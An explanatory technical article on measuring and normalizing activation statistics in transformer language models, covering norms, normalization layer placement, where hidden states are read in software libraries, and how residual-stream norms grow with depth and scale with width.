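# Normalizing activation statistics for comparison across layers and across language models of different width

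## What an activation statistic measures and where it is read

A transformer language model turns text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers often reduce a vector of activations to a single number, called an activation statistic, such as the vector's length or the share of its size that comes from a few large entries. They treat a change in this statistic as a sign that the model's internal state has changed. But the statistic's raw value also depends on things unrelated to the input, such as which layer they measure and how many numbers each vector holds. Normalizing the statistic corrects for these dependencies so that values from different layers or models can be compared.

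Transformers also contain normalization layers, which rescale activations while the model runs and are separate from any correction a researcher makes afterwards. These layers can erase the quantity that the researcher means to measure.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

Before the network runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table gives each token a starting vector of d numbers, or coordinates; d is the model's width, also called its hidden dimension. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers. Each block contains two sub-layers: attention, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. With normalization left aside, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, write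 a block as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each of the two sub-layers adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A hidden state is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. In models such as Llama 3, the last layer's hidden state passes through one more normalization layer, the final norm, before a matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

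*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why a difference between two inputs changes from layer to layer, even though the stream is a sum. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, the input to every later sub-layer changes, and the sub-layer's output changes nonlinearly in response. The later state therefore does not differ by v or by any simple function of v. Researchers have to measure a contrast at layer 20 directly because they cannot infer it from the contrast at layer 10.

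### Five measures of size

Most activation statistics start from one of five quantities, illustrated here for a hidden state with d = 4 coordinates, x = (1, −1, 3, 5). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 10. The mean absolute value is the L1 norm divided by d, 10/4 = 2.5. The L2 norm, or ordinary geometric length, is the square root of the sum of squares, √(1 + 1 + 9 + 25) = 6. The root mean square (RMS) is the L2 norm divided by √d, 6/2 = 3. The standard deviation is the RMS after subtracting the vector's own mean, 2, from each coordinate. This subtraction gives (−1, −3, 1, 3), so the standard deviation is √(20/4), or about 2.24.

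| Statistic | Definition | (1, −1, 3, 5) | Same vector minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Σ\|xᵢ\| | 10 | 8 |
| Mean absolute value | L1 / d | 2.5 | 2 |
| L2 norm | √(Σxᵢ²) | 6 | 4.47 |
| RMS | L2 / √d | 3 | 2.24 |
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / d) | 2.24 | 2.24 |

RMS and standard deviation are related by RMS² = mean² + (standard deviation)², which here gives 9 = 4 + 5. They are equal exactly when the mean of the coordinates is zero, as in the last column. The standard deviation in the table measures the spread of coordinates within one vector. Papers also use the term for a different quantity, the spread of a statistic across many inputs.

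The L2 norm and the RMS differ only by a factor that is constant within a model, so they rank that model's inputs in the same order. The L1 norm can give a different order. The vector (6, 0, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm and RMS as x, but its L1 norm is 6 instead of 10 because only one of its entries is nonzero.

Such disagreements also occur in trained models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed the largest coordinates of small language models through training, tracking the magnitude of single coordinates, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one, and the RMS of the whole vector. The ratio could keep rising while the largest coordinate shrank, because the median shrank faster. Anyone reporting only the ratio would have concluded that the large activation was still growing.

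### What a normalization layer removes

Two kinds of normalization layer are in common use. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned multiplier gᵢ (the gain) and a learned offset bᵢ (the bias) to each coordinate:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

RMSNorm skips the subtraction and the bias:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x)

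In practice the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

Suppose every gain equals 1. RMSNorm then turns the example vector into (0.33, −0.33, 1, 1.67), whose L2 norm is 2, the square root of d. An input ten times as large, (10, −10, 30, 50), gives the same output. Dividing any nonzero vector x by ‖x‖/√d leaves a vector of length √d. In a model of width 4,096, every normalized hidden state therefore has an L2 norm of 64, so the norm carries no information about the input. Kan and colleagues state the general result for LayerNorm, whose outputs lie on an ellipsoid. The gains determine its shape, and the bias is its centre. With gains of 1 and no bias, the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius √d.

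With learned gains, the L2 norm after RMSNorm varies between inputs again, but it depends on how much of the vector lies along high-gain coordinates, not on the vector's original size. For example, suppose the gains are (1, 1, 1, 2) and the inputs are x and (5, −1, 3, 1), which holds nearly the same values in a different order. Both inputs have an L2 norm of 6, but after RMSNorm their norms are 3.51 and 2.08. RMSNorm also changes what the mean absolute value measures. Before the layer, it measures magnitude. After RMSNorm without a gain, it equals the old mean absolute value divided by the old RMS (2.5/3, or 0.83, for x), which measures how evenly the magnitude is spread across coordinates.

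The placement of the normalization layers determines which vectors lose their original size. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three placements. In the formulas below, x is the state entering a sub-layer F and y is the state leaving it.

| Placement | Formula | What has a fixed RMS, gain and bias aside |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | y = Norm(x + F(x)) | The residual stream itself, after every sub-layer |
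| Pre-norm | y = x + F(Norm(x)) | Only the copy of the state that enters F |
| Peri-norm | y = x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | The copy that enters F and the update that F adds |

The original 2017 transformer used Post-norm, and Pre-norm later became the usual choice. Kim and colleagues coined the name Peri-LN (here Peri-norm) for a scheme they attribute to the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The full scheme also normalizes the embeddings before the first block.

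In a Post-norm model, the norm of the residual stream is roughly flat across depth because the architecture guarantees it, so the flatness doesn't show what the model is doing. In Pre-norm and Peri-norm models the norm is free to v, and it usually grows with depth. A large norm in a Pre-norm model still needs careful interpretation. McClendon and colleagues point out that each sub-layer there receives a normalized copy of the hidden state, so what the next block computes depends far more on the state's direction than on its scale. Doubling a hidden state leaves the next attention update practically unchanged, but adding that update to the longer vector turns it through a smaller angle.

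### Reading points

The phrase "the activation at layer 12" can refer to several vectors. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, a source listing from a library for inspecting transformers, uses separate names for the residual stream before a block (`resid_pre`), after attention (`resid_mid`) and after the MLP (`resid_post`). It also names the updates that attention and the MLP contribute and the output of each normalization layer. The state after one block's MLP is also the state before the next block, so an off-by-one error in layer numbering is easy to miss. In a Post-norm block, even "after attention" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies whether they read the activation before or after the normalization layer.

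The most consequential ambiguity is at the end of the network. Many researchers get hidden states from Hugging Face's transformers library, which can return a tuple called `hidden_states`. The tuple has one entry for the embeddings and one for each layer's output, so a model with 32 blocks yields 33 entries. According to the library's *Model outputs* documentation page, the last entry may not match the separately returned `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalize or otherwise process the last state before returning it. The last entry therefore may not be the residual stream after the last block. The documentation does not list which models apply this processing, or in which versions of the library.

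The Transformers version can matter because the code that collects hidden states has changed. Each model's own code used to gather them. According to *model output tracing*, a Transformers guide for people who add models to the library, hooks now record the output of each block as it runs. A hook on the last block captures the state before the final norm, though later code could still replace that entry before the function returns. Checking that the last entry equals `last_hidden_state` does not show that it is the block's unnormalized output, since both may have passed through the final norm.

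A few lines of code can test whether the last entry has already been through the final norm. The code takes that entry for several tokens, subtracts the norm's bias if it has one, divides each coordinate by the gain that the model's code applies, and computes the RMS. If the RMS is 1 for every token, up to rounding, the norm has already been applied. Other software handles the final norm differently. *Hidden State Extraction*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models, states that last-layer hidden states come without the output norm. Modular's library for running models offers every token's hidden states in two forms, one of them after the final norm. Two laboratories could therefore publish different "last-layer norms" for the same model and prompt.

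This error can make the final block appear to remove a difference between groups of prompts. Suppose two groups differ in L2 norm at every layer of a Pre-norm model, but the difference collapses at the last entry. If that entry is normalized, RMSNorm alone would cause the collapse, whether or not the final block brought the groups together.

### Token positions and averages

A prompt of 100 tokens has 100 hidden states at every layer, so summarizing the prompt with a single number requires choosing among them or pooling them. This choice can determine the result in advance. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token's hidden state is therefore identical in any two prompts that begin with the same token, so a contrast measured there is zero whatever follows. The last token's hidden state can depend on the whole prompt,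 but that token may be a full stop in one prompt and a noun in another.

The first token often has a far larger norm than the rest, so the average norm over a prompt can depend heavily on the prompt's length. If the first token has a norm of 1,000 and every other token has a norm of 10, the average is 109 over a 10-token prompt and 19.9 over a 100-token prompt. The result also depends on whether the norm is taken before or after averaging. Two tokens with the states (3, 4) and (−3, −4) each have an L2 norm of 5, so the average of their norms is 5, but the norm of their average is 0.

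Published work differs in which tokens it measures. Kan and colleagues bound the mean absolute value and the variance over all coordinates of all tokens together. McClendon and colleagues measure only the token with the largest activations, which they locate separately in each model because it is not always the first. By default, vLLM saves states only for the prompt's tokens, but users can request the generated tokens as well.

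### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between two inputs, or two groups of inputs, at one layer of one model. Width, weights and depth are the same for both, so their activation statistics can be compared in raw units. The researcher has to keep the reading point and the token position (or pooling rule) the same, and should match the prompts in length and formatting. If one group's prompts are longer, a difference in average norm may come from the first token alone.

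Finding the layer at which a contrast is largest is harder, because the typical size of a hidden state changes from layer to layer even when the inputs, the tokens and the reading point within each block stay the same, as they must. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, this size grows by about 4.5 percent per layer. Suppose two groups of prompts differ by 6 units of L2 norm both at an early layer, where a typical norm is 60, and at a late one, where it is 600. The contrasts are equal in raw units, but relative to the typical norm the early one is larger, at 10 percent against 1 percent. If norms vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 12 at the early layer and 2 at the late one, however, the late contrast is clearer, at 3 standard deviations against 0.5. The researcher therefore has to say first whether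 "largest" is relative to the size of the state or to its ordinary variation.

A comparison of one contrast across several models holds even less constant. The text can be the same, but different tokenizers may split it differently, so a position needs a description such as "the last token of the question" rather than a number. The reading point must be the same relative to the normalization layers, and the statistic and pooling rule must match. The researcher cannot hold width, depth, gains or the placement of normalization fixed, because these come with each model. Individual coordinates do not correspond either, even between training runs of one architecture. McClendon and colleagues examined three versions of the open model Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, and identified the three coordinates that dominate in each version at the token with the largest activations. No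 two versions shared any of these coordinates. Comparing coordinate 357 in one run with coordinate 357 in another is therefore meaningless, but the RMS treats all coordinates alike, so it at least has the same definition in both. Dividing the L2 norm by √d to get the RMS adjusts only for the number of coordinates, not for the other differences between the models.

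## How activation norms change with depth

The norm of a hidden state usually grows as it passes through a Pre-norm model. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner gave the first systematic account of this growth in their 2023 work *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, which is the source of the 4.5 percent figure for GPT2-XL. They had GPT-4 write dozens of passages resembling GPT-2's training text, added a few of their own, and ran them all through the model. They recorded the L2 norm of the residual stream at every layer and token position, and excluded the outlier token at the first position from their averages.

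From layer 5 to layer 41 of the model's 48 layers, the norm rose by a nearly constant factor of about 1.045 per layer. It doubled roughly every 16 layers and grew by a factor of about 4.9 (1.045³⁶) over the 36 steps.

Heimersheim and Turner repeated the measurement on other sizes of GPT-2 and on the open model families OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia. Most of the curves had long stretches of exponential growth, which appear as straight lines on a plot of the log norm against the layer number. In the smallest models, distilgpt2 and GPT-2 small, the norm grew faster than exponentially.

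### Three growth laws

The shape of the curve depends on how the sub-layers' updates add up. When a sub-layer adds an update u to a state h, the squared norm becomes

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

The dot product h·u is positive if the update points partly along the state, zero if the two are perpendicular, and negative if the update cancels part of the state. Growth in the norm therefore depends on both the length of the updates and their angle to the state.

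Suppose the updates have length 1 and independent random directions. The middle term averages to zero, so each update adds 1 to the squared norm on average. After L updates the squared norm is L on average, and the norm is about √L. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this argument. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same law by following the variance of activations through each component of a Pre-norm model. The output variance grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the norm grows as the square root of the number of layers.

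If the updates all point in the same direction instead, their lengths add directly, and the norm after L updates is L.

Exponential growth requires updates that lengthen along with the state. If each update's length is a fixed fraction c of the current norm, an aligned update multiplies the norm by 1 + c and a perpendicular one by √(1 + c²). The growth compounds because this factor is the same at every layer. To produce growth of 4.5 percent, an aligned update has to be 4.5 percent as long as the state, but a perpendicular one has to be 30 percent as long. When Heimersheim and Turner combined their measured update lengths as if the updates were perpendicular to the state, they got far too little growth. Assuming full alignment gave far too much, so the real updates pointed partly along the existing state.

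The table applies the three laws to layers 5 through 41, with the layer number standing for the number of updates.

| Updates | Norm after L updates | Growth factor at layer ℓ | Total factor, layers 5 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length, independent directions | √L | about 1 + 1/(2ℓ) | 2.9 |
| Equal length, same direction | L | 1 + 1/ℓ | 8.2 |
| Proportional to the current norm (4.5 percent growth) | proportional to 1.045ᴸ | 1.045 | 4.9 |

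The evidence for exponential growth is the steady ratio from one layer to the next, which under the linear law would fall from 1.2 at layer 5 to 1.02 at layer 41. The total growth factor of 4.9 is not evidence, because it is smaller than the linear law gives over this range, and some mixture of equal-length updates could also produce it.

### Why later updates are longer

One possible explanation for exponential growth is that inputs with larger norms produce outputs with larger norms. An attention head is linear when its attention pattern is held fixed, so doubling its input doubles its output. Updates would then be proportional to the state, and the norm would compound even if every layer had the same weights.

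In a Pre-norm model, a longer residual stream cannot by itself produce longer updates, because normalization removes its length before each sub-layer receives it. If the layers also had similar weights, one would expect updates of similar length at every depth, and the stream's norm would grow linearly or with the square root of depth. But in GPT2-XL, the MLP updates grew at about the same exponential rate as the stream. The attention updates did too until about layer 30, after which they grew more slowly than the stream.

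Heimersheim and Turner considered two theories of why later layers produce outputs with larger norms. The simpler one is that later layers have larger weights or gains, so the same normalized input gives a larger output. The other is that some property of the input survives normalization, changes with depth, and affects the output's norm. They suggested that this property might be the number of features (separate pieces of information) in a hidden state.

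A simplified version of their example shows how the alternative could work. The vectors x = ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and y = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 1. Suppose an MLP has two units with input weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1, 0), and each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For x, the sums are 2 and 0, so only the first unit is active. For y, both sums are 1, so both units are active. The outputs have lengths 1 and √2, although the inputs are equally long.

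To separate the theories, Heimersheim and Turner fed the MLPs random vectors drawn from the same normal distribution at every layer, so any growth in the outputs had to come from the MLPs themselves. The outputs grew at the expected 4.5 percent per layer between layers 30 and 43. For attention, they examined the matrix that each of a layer's 25 heads uses to convert its input into its output. The overall size of these matrices, measured by the square root of the sum of their squared entries, grew at roughly the same rate as the real attention updates.

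Both results favour the theory of larger weights, but they do not fully explain the growth. Random inputs produced attention outputs about five times as long as the real ones. The MLP outputs were also much too long, because random vectors activated about four times as many hidden units as real hidden states did. The MLP weight matrices themselves did not grow by 4.5 percent per layer, but the fraction of active hidden units rose roughly exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, and it rose for random inputs too.

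The gains may cause part of the effect. Heimersheim and Turner's software multiplied each normalization layer's gain into the weight matrix that follows it, so the larger weights they measured could partly be larger gains. *Learning in Compact Spaces* also points to the gains, because training penalizes large weights. Many training programs exempt the gains from this penalty, known as weight decay, so storing a larger scale in them would incur the least penalty.

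Heimersheim and Turner guess that training favours norm growth because a sub-layer that receives only a normalized copy of the state cannot easily cancel an earlier contribution, but can outweigh it with a longer one. According to *Learning in Compact Spaces*, after L independent updates of length 1, a new update needs a length of about √L to match the accumulated state in length. If every later update were as long as the current state and at right angles to it, the squared norm would double and the norm would grow by 41 percent with each update. GPT2-XL's norm grows much more slowly, so most of its updates alter the state without overwriting it.

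The random-input test also matters for anyone using the norm to detect changes in a model's internal state. The layers' own parameters produce much of the growth, so a fivefold rise between layers 5 and 41 is mainly a property of GPT2-XL, not a response to a particular prompt.

### Upper bounds on growth in trained models

Kan and colleagues studied the question using optimal control theory, which deals with how to steer a system toward a goal. They treated the layers as time steps, each layer's update as the steering, and the training loss as a score given only to the final state. In a Pre-norm model without weight decay, this score doesn't limit the size of the updates, and they proved that the optimal solution can contain arbitrarily large ones.

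Weight decay restores a limit. For a Pre-norm model with D blocks, width d and an input of n tokens, the mean absolute value of the final coordinates satisfies

mean |x| ≤ (1 + C)ᴰ · ‖X₀‖ / √(nd)

Here ‖X₀‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all the starting vectors, and C depends on the strength of the weight decay. The limit is exponential in the number of blocks. For a Peri-norm model the corresponding result is

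mean |x| ≤ ‖X₀‖ / √(nd) + 2D(γ + β)

where γ and β are the largest gain and the largest bias, in absolute value, among the layers that normalize the updates. Each of the 2D sub-layers can add only a vector of limited size, and in the worst case all these vectors point the same way. The mean absolute value therefore grows at most linearly with depth, and the variance, which scales with the square of the coordinates, grows at most quadratically.

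Both theorems give upper bounds, so neither shows that a model's hidden states grow at all. Take a Peri-norm model with 32 blocks, gains of 1, no biases and a starting RMS of 1. The upper bound on the mean absolute value is 1 + 64 = 65. If the 64 updates have independent directions, the final RMS is √65, or about 8.1, and if they cancel in pairs, it is 1. All these outcomes satisfy the Peri-norm theorem. The theorem does exclude exponential growth with depth, as long as the gains and biases stay within fixed limits. The Pre-norm theorem permits exponential growth but doesn't imply it. When Kan and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 XL with tuned weight decay, its hidden states grew more slowly than the exponential bound.

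Kim and colleagues reached a lower estimate for Peri-norm by assuming that each normalized update adds a nearly constant amount to the variance. The variance then grows linearly with depth, and the norm grows as the square root of depth. They treat the updates as uncorrelated with the state, whereas the bound of Kan and colleagues also covers full alignment. The two results are therefore compatible, and finding where a given model falls between them requires measurement.

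### Measured curves and exceptions

Measurements on newer models confirm that norms usually grow with depth, but no single growth rate describes them all. In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found nearly exponential growth in the Pre-norm version. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared Pre-norm models of equal width in controlled runs and found that those with more layers had higher variance in their last hidden states.

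*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) compares three released models. Over the layers analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. Gemma 2 is a Peri-norm design, so its lower figure fits the theory, though the models differ in many ways besides normalization. The paper also reports per-layer growth factors of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma 2 and 1.326 for Qwen3. The Qwen3 factor cannot hold over many layers, because at that rate the norm would reach 4.4 times its starting value after little more than five layers and about 280 times after twenty.

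*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the L2 norm stayed fairly stable through the first three-quarters of the layers and then rose sharply in the last quarter. An average growth rate for such a model would overstate growth in most layers and understate it in the final ones.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* took its hidden states from the models' written-out reasoning. Features related to reasoning became more active in the last quarter of the layers, where the norm also rose, and the paper takes this as support for a distinct late stage of reasoning. But any two quantities that rise late in the network will match like this, whatever causes them, and the norm of a Pre-norm model tends to rise with depth on ordinary text too. Comparing reasoning with other kinds of text at the same layers would give stronger evidence, because it would hold depth constant.

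In other models the growth starts earlier. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measures five layers in each of three models, all before the final layers, and reports that the mean norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Llama's norms grew fastest, but those in GPT-J and Pythia were still 4.8 to 20.1 times as large at every measured layer, so the growth rate does not indicate the absolute size.

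In several models that Heimersheim and Turner tested from the EleutherAI family, which includes GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm decreased in the late layers. This surprised them because an update can shorten the state only by cancelling part of it, and a sub-layer doesn't receive the state's true length. They suggested that a trained model might still predict the length well enough to cancel some of the vector. Averages of the norm often exclude a few outlier tokens, whose norms change differently with depth. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the norm of these tokens keeps rising in Llama 3.1 and Mistral but peaks sharply at one layer in Qwen3.

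The original Post-norm design, which keeps the norm roughly flat by construction, is the clearest exception. However, a model called Post-norm may not have a flat norm. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) classes OLMo 2 as Post-norm because the model normalizes only the output of each sub-layer, while Kim and colleagues count it among the Peri-norm models. OLMo 2 normalizes that output before adding it, in the form x + Norm(F(x)), so the sum can still grow. A researcher should check the formula in the model's code before expecting a flat curve.

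### Is the growth a defect?

Researchers disagree about whether this growth harms a model. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep layers in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families are much less effective than expected, and attributes this to Pre-norm. A large state dilutes each block's update. If the state has a norm of 600 and a block adds an update of norm 6, the block changes the state by at most about one percent. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a layer as close to an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, even though the layer takes as much compute as any other.

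Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of the normalization layers in block ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so that block 25 receives an input one-fifth as large as it otherwise would. In their experiments with models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters, this improved pre-training over ordinary Pre-norm, and the gain carried over to fine-tuning. Peri-norm counters the same growth by normalizing the updates. According to Srivastava and Kanan's summary, the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the plain sum of updates with a learned combination that keeps the norm bounded.

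These successes show that the remedies can help, but not that variance growth was the problem. The mathematical argument for the curse, as restated in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, assumes that variance grows exponentially and derives the consequences for training, so it isn't evidence that a given model's variance grows that way. In the same paper's controlled runs, deeper models had both higher final variance and less effective layers, but adding layers changes much more than the variance.

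Attempts to suppress norm growth directly have had mixed results. Li and colleagues normalized the embeddings of their 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-norm model, which raised the initial norm from about 2 to about 45 and flattened the curve in the early layers. However, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.4. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tests LayerNorm Scaling with three measures of how much a model uses its later layers and finds no discernible improvement over the baseline. On these measures, the method concentrated computation in earlier layers, although it was meant to increase the use of later ones.

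Kan and colleagues multiplied every update by 0.1, which greatly reduced the growth in activation norms. In their largest Pre-norm model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.88 with or without the change. In the smallest, with 124 million parameters, the loss fell from 5.43 to 3.13 because the unscaled model had trained unstably. Part of the case against growth is therefore about training stability. In a separate test at the smallest size, one of five Pre-norm runs diverged with weight decay, and three of five diverged without it. No Peri-norm run diverged.

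Srivastava and Kanan reject the premise that the growth of the residual stream is a defect. They examined the gains of 16 released models from nine families and found that in most of them the gains before or after the MLP change systematically with depth. In Llama 2 7B, the typical gain increases almost steadily from layer to layer. The gain vector also changes direction, and when projected onto a plane, the vectors of successive layers trace an arc of about 143 degrees. About 99 percent of the coordinates follow nearly the same rising curve, and the remaining outliers produce the rotation. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this pattern as a code for the layer's position, and the growth of the residual stream as a reflection of that code.

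The pattern has exceptions. The gains before attention showed no clear relation to depth in the Pre-norm models, and neither did the MLP gains of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B. In Phi-2, the direction of the gains changed with depth, but their size did not clearly change. Even where the pattern is strong, it shows only that an observer could infer the layer number from the gains, not that the model uses them for that purpose. Each block in an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so it can behave differently from its neighbours without any signal of its position.

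Training experiments with LayerRoPE provide stronger evidence. LayerRoPE replaces the separate gains of all layers with one shared gain vector for each type of location, which it rescales and rotates according to the layer number. Training determines the strength of the rescaling and rotation. A LayerRoPE model with 1.3 billion parameters reached the loss of an ordinary Pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. Its residual stream grew more, ending with four times the variance of the Pre-norm model's and therefore twice the RMS. On a Peri-norm base, the variance was 94 times as high. In very narrow models with up to 512 layers, LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, while Peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.

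These results are evidence against the idea that a large residual stream is inherently harmful, but they don't establish that its size caused the improvement. LayerRoPE learned to shrink each sub-layer's input and enlarge the output added to the stream, so the stream's growth coincided with a change in the sub-layers' inputs. Rotation alone, without scaling by depth, also lowered the loss of a small Peri-norm model from 3.072 to 3.053, compared with 3.025 for the full method.

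In a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Srivastava and Kanan trained with LayerNorm Scaling, the learned gains largely undid the reduction that the method prescribes. By the last of 24 layers, the method should have cut the inputs to about 20 percent of their first-layer scale, but at the attention inputs, gain and reduction together never brought the scale below about 75 percent. The model still ended with residual variance roughly 3.5 times lower than ordinary Pre-norm. In the main comparison at this size, LayerNorm Scaling averaged 50.9 percent on eight language tasks, Pre-norm 48.0 percent and LayerRoPE 52.6 percent. LayerNorm Scaling had the smallest residual stream and LayerRoPE the largest, yet both outperformed Pre-norm, so a model's typical norm is a poor guide to how well its deep layers work.

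## How activation norms scale with width

The L2 norm of a hidden state varies with depth within a model, and it also varies with width between models. A wider hidden state has more coordinates, so its norm will be larger even if its coordinates are no larger. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the norm by √d, where d is the width, to get the root mean square (RMS) of the coordinates.

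### Where the square root comes from

The squared L2 norm of a d-dimensional hidden state is the sum of its squared coordinates. If the squares average s², the sum is d·s² and the norm is s√d. This holds for every vector because s is the RMS by definition. The norm grows in proportion to √d only if s stays the same as d increases. In that case, a model four times as wide has hidden states with twice the norm.

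The L1 norm is d times the mean absolute value, so if coordinates keep their size it grows in proportion to d.

The largest coordinate grows much more slowly with width than the Euclidean norm does. Suppose the d coordinates are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that a draw exceeds t in absolute value falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so about d·e^(−t²/2) of the draws should exceed t. That number falls to one at t = √(2 ln d), and the largest coordinate in absolute value lies near this t.

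| Statistic of a Gaussian vector | Growth with d | d = 1,536 | d = 8,192 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | d | 1,226 | 6,536 | 5.33 |
| L2 norm | √d | 39.2 | 90.5 | 2.31 |
| Largest coordinate | about √(2 ln d) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.11 |
| RMS | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula for the largest coordinate is about 0.3 too high at these widths, but the ratio it gives between the two widths is nearly right. The two vectors came from the same distribution and both have an RMS of 1, but their L2 norms are 39 and 91. Because the norm varies by only about 0.7 from draw to draw at either width, this gap could be mistaken for a clear difference between the models.

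Each statistic needs its own correction for width. After dividing by √d, the wider model's L1 norm would still be 2.3 times the narrower model's. The same division would make the wider model's largest coordinate look about half as large as the narrower model's, at 0.047 against 0.098.

Real hidden states are not Gaussian in the model's own coordinates. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication about how neural networks work internally, measured the kurtosis of residual-stream coordinates. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for one with more extreme values. The distribution they found was far from Gaussian, but when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same states, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

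A rotation preserves the L2 norm, and therefore the RMS, but it can change the other statistics. For example, rotating (6, 0, 0, 0) into (3, 3, 3, 3) leaves the L2 norm at 6, doubles the L1 norm to 12 and halves the largest coordinate. The √d law for the L2 norm therefore doesn't require Gaussian coordinates, but the table's values for the L1 norm and the largest coordinate assume them, and a few outlier coordinates can make those values badly wrong.

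### Why coordinates might keep their size

Dividing an activation's norm by √d corrects for width only if the typical size of a coordinate does not depend on width. We can expect this to hold before training. A layer computes each output coordinate as a weighted sum of d input coordinates. Suppose the input coordinates have RMS s and the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The d terms then add an average of s²/d each to the variance of the output, for a total of s², so the output has about the same RMS as the input, whatever the width.

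During training the weights stop being independent of the inputs. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. In the simplest case, with one training example and no momentum, the weight changes all push a given output coordinate in the same direction. They add up instead of partly cancelling, and the coordinate shifts by η times the L1 norm of the input. That norm grows in proportion to the width d, so the same learning rate causes a shift 5.3 times as large at width 8,192 as at width 1,536. Dividing the learning rate by the width cancels this effect.

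The maximal update parametrization, or μP, builds this adjustment into a set of training rules. It came out of Tensor Programs, a mathematical framework for analyzing networks as their width goes to infinity. As *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) summarizes the rules, hidden weights start with variance 1/d, and the learning rate is a base value divided by d. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), the rules aim to make the size of a layer's outputs independent of width at initialization, and to keep the sizes of the hidden features and the network's final output independent of width during training.

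Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derived the same rules with ordinary linear algebra. They required both the hidden state and its change after a training step to have an L2 norm proportional to √d. A matrix that turns inputs of width m into outputs of width n must then scale the length of vectors by a factor of about √(n/m), or about 1 for a square matrix. They therefore set the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can scale any vector's length, to about √(n/m).

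The spectral norm of each update to the matrix has to scale in the same way, even though the update may barely change the individual weights. In a matrix with 1,600 rows and columns, the initial weights have a typical size of 1/40, and an update with a spectral norm of 1 changes them by only about 1/1,600. The update still matters because it lines up with the input.

The result allows large differences in RMS between models. Yang and colleagues write the norm as Θ(√d), meaning it lies between c√d and C√d for some positive constants c and C once the width is large enough. The constants can depend on depth, the amount of training data and the learning-rate schedule. With c = 0.5 and C = 20, one model could have an RMS of 1 and another an RMS of 16. The theory describes widening a network while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, so it does not predict that two separately designed models will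 have equal RMS.

Two networks could also have activations with the same RMS even though training changed them much less in the wider network. Under the neural tangent parametrization, an alternative to μP, hidden coordinates start at a width-independent size but move less during training as the network gets wider. When Yang and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons of different widths under both schemes, the average relative change in the features stayed about constant with μP and shrank with width under the neural tangent parametrization.

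### Tests during training

Researchers check a μP implementation by training the same architecture at several widths and comparing the sizes of its activations. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) reports such a check on a Llama-2-style model with widths from 128 to 2,048 and five random seeds. The RMS of the layer outputs followed the same curve at every width. This directly supports dividing activation norms by √d, but the conditions were favourable because the models differed only in width and the settings μP adjusts for it, and training lasted 20 steps.

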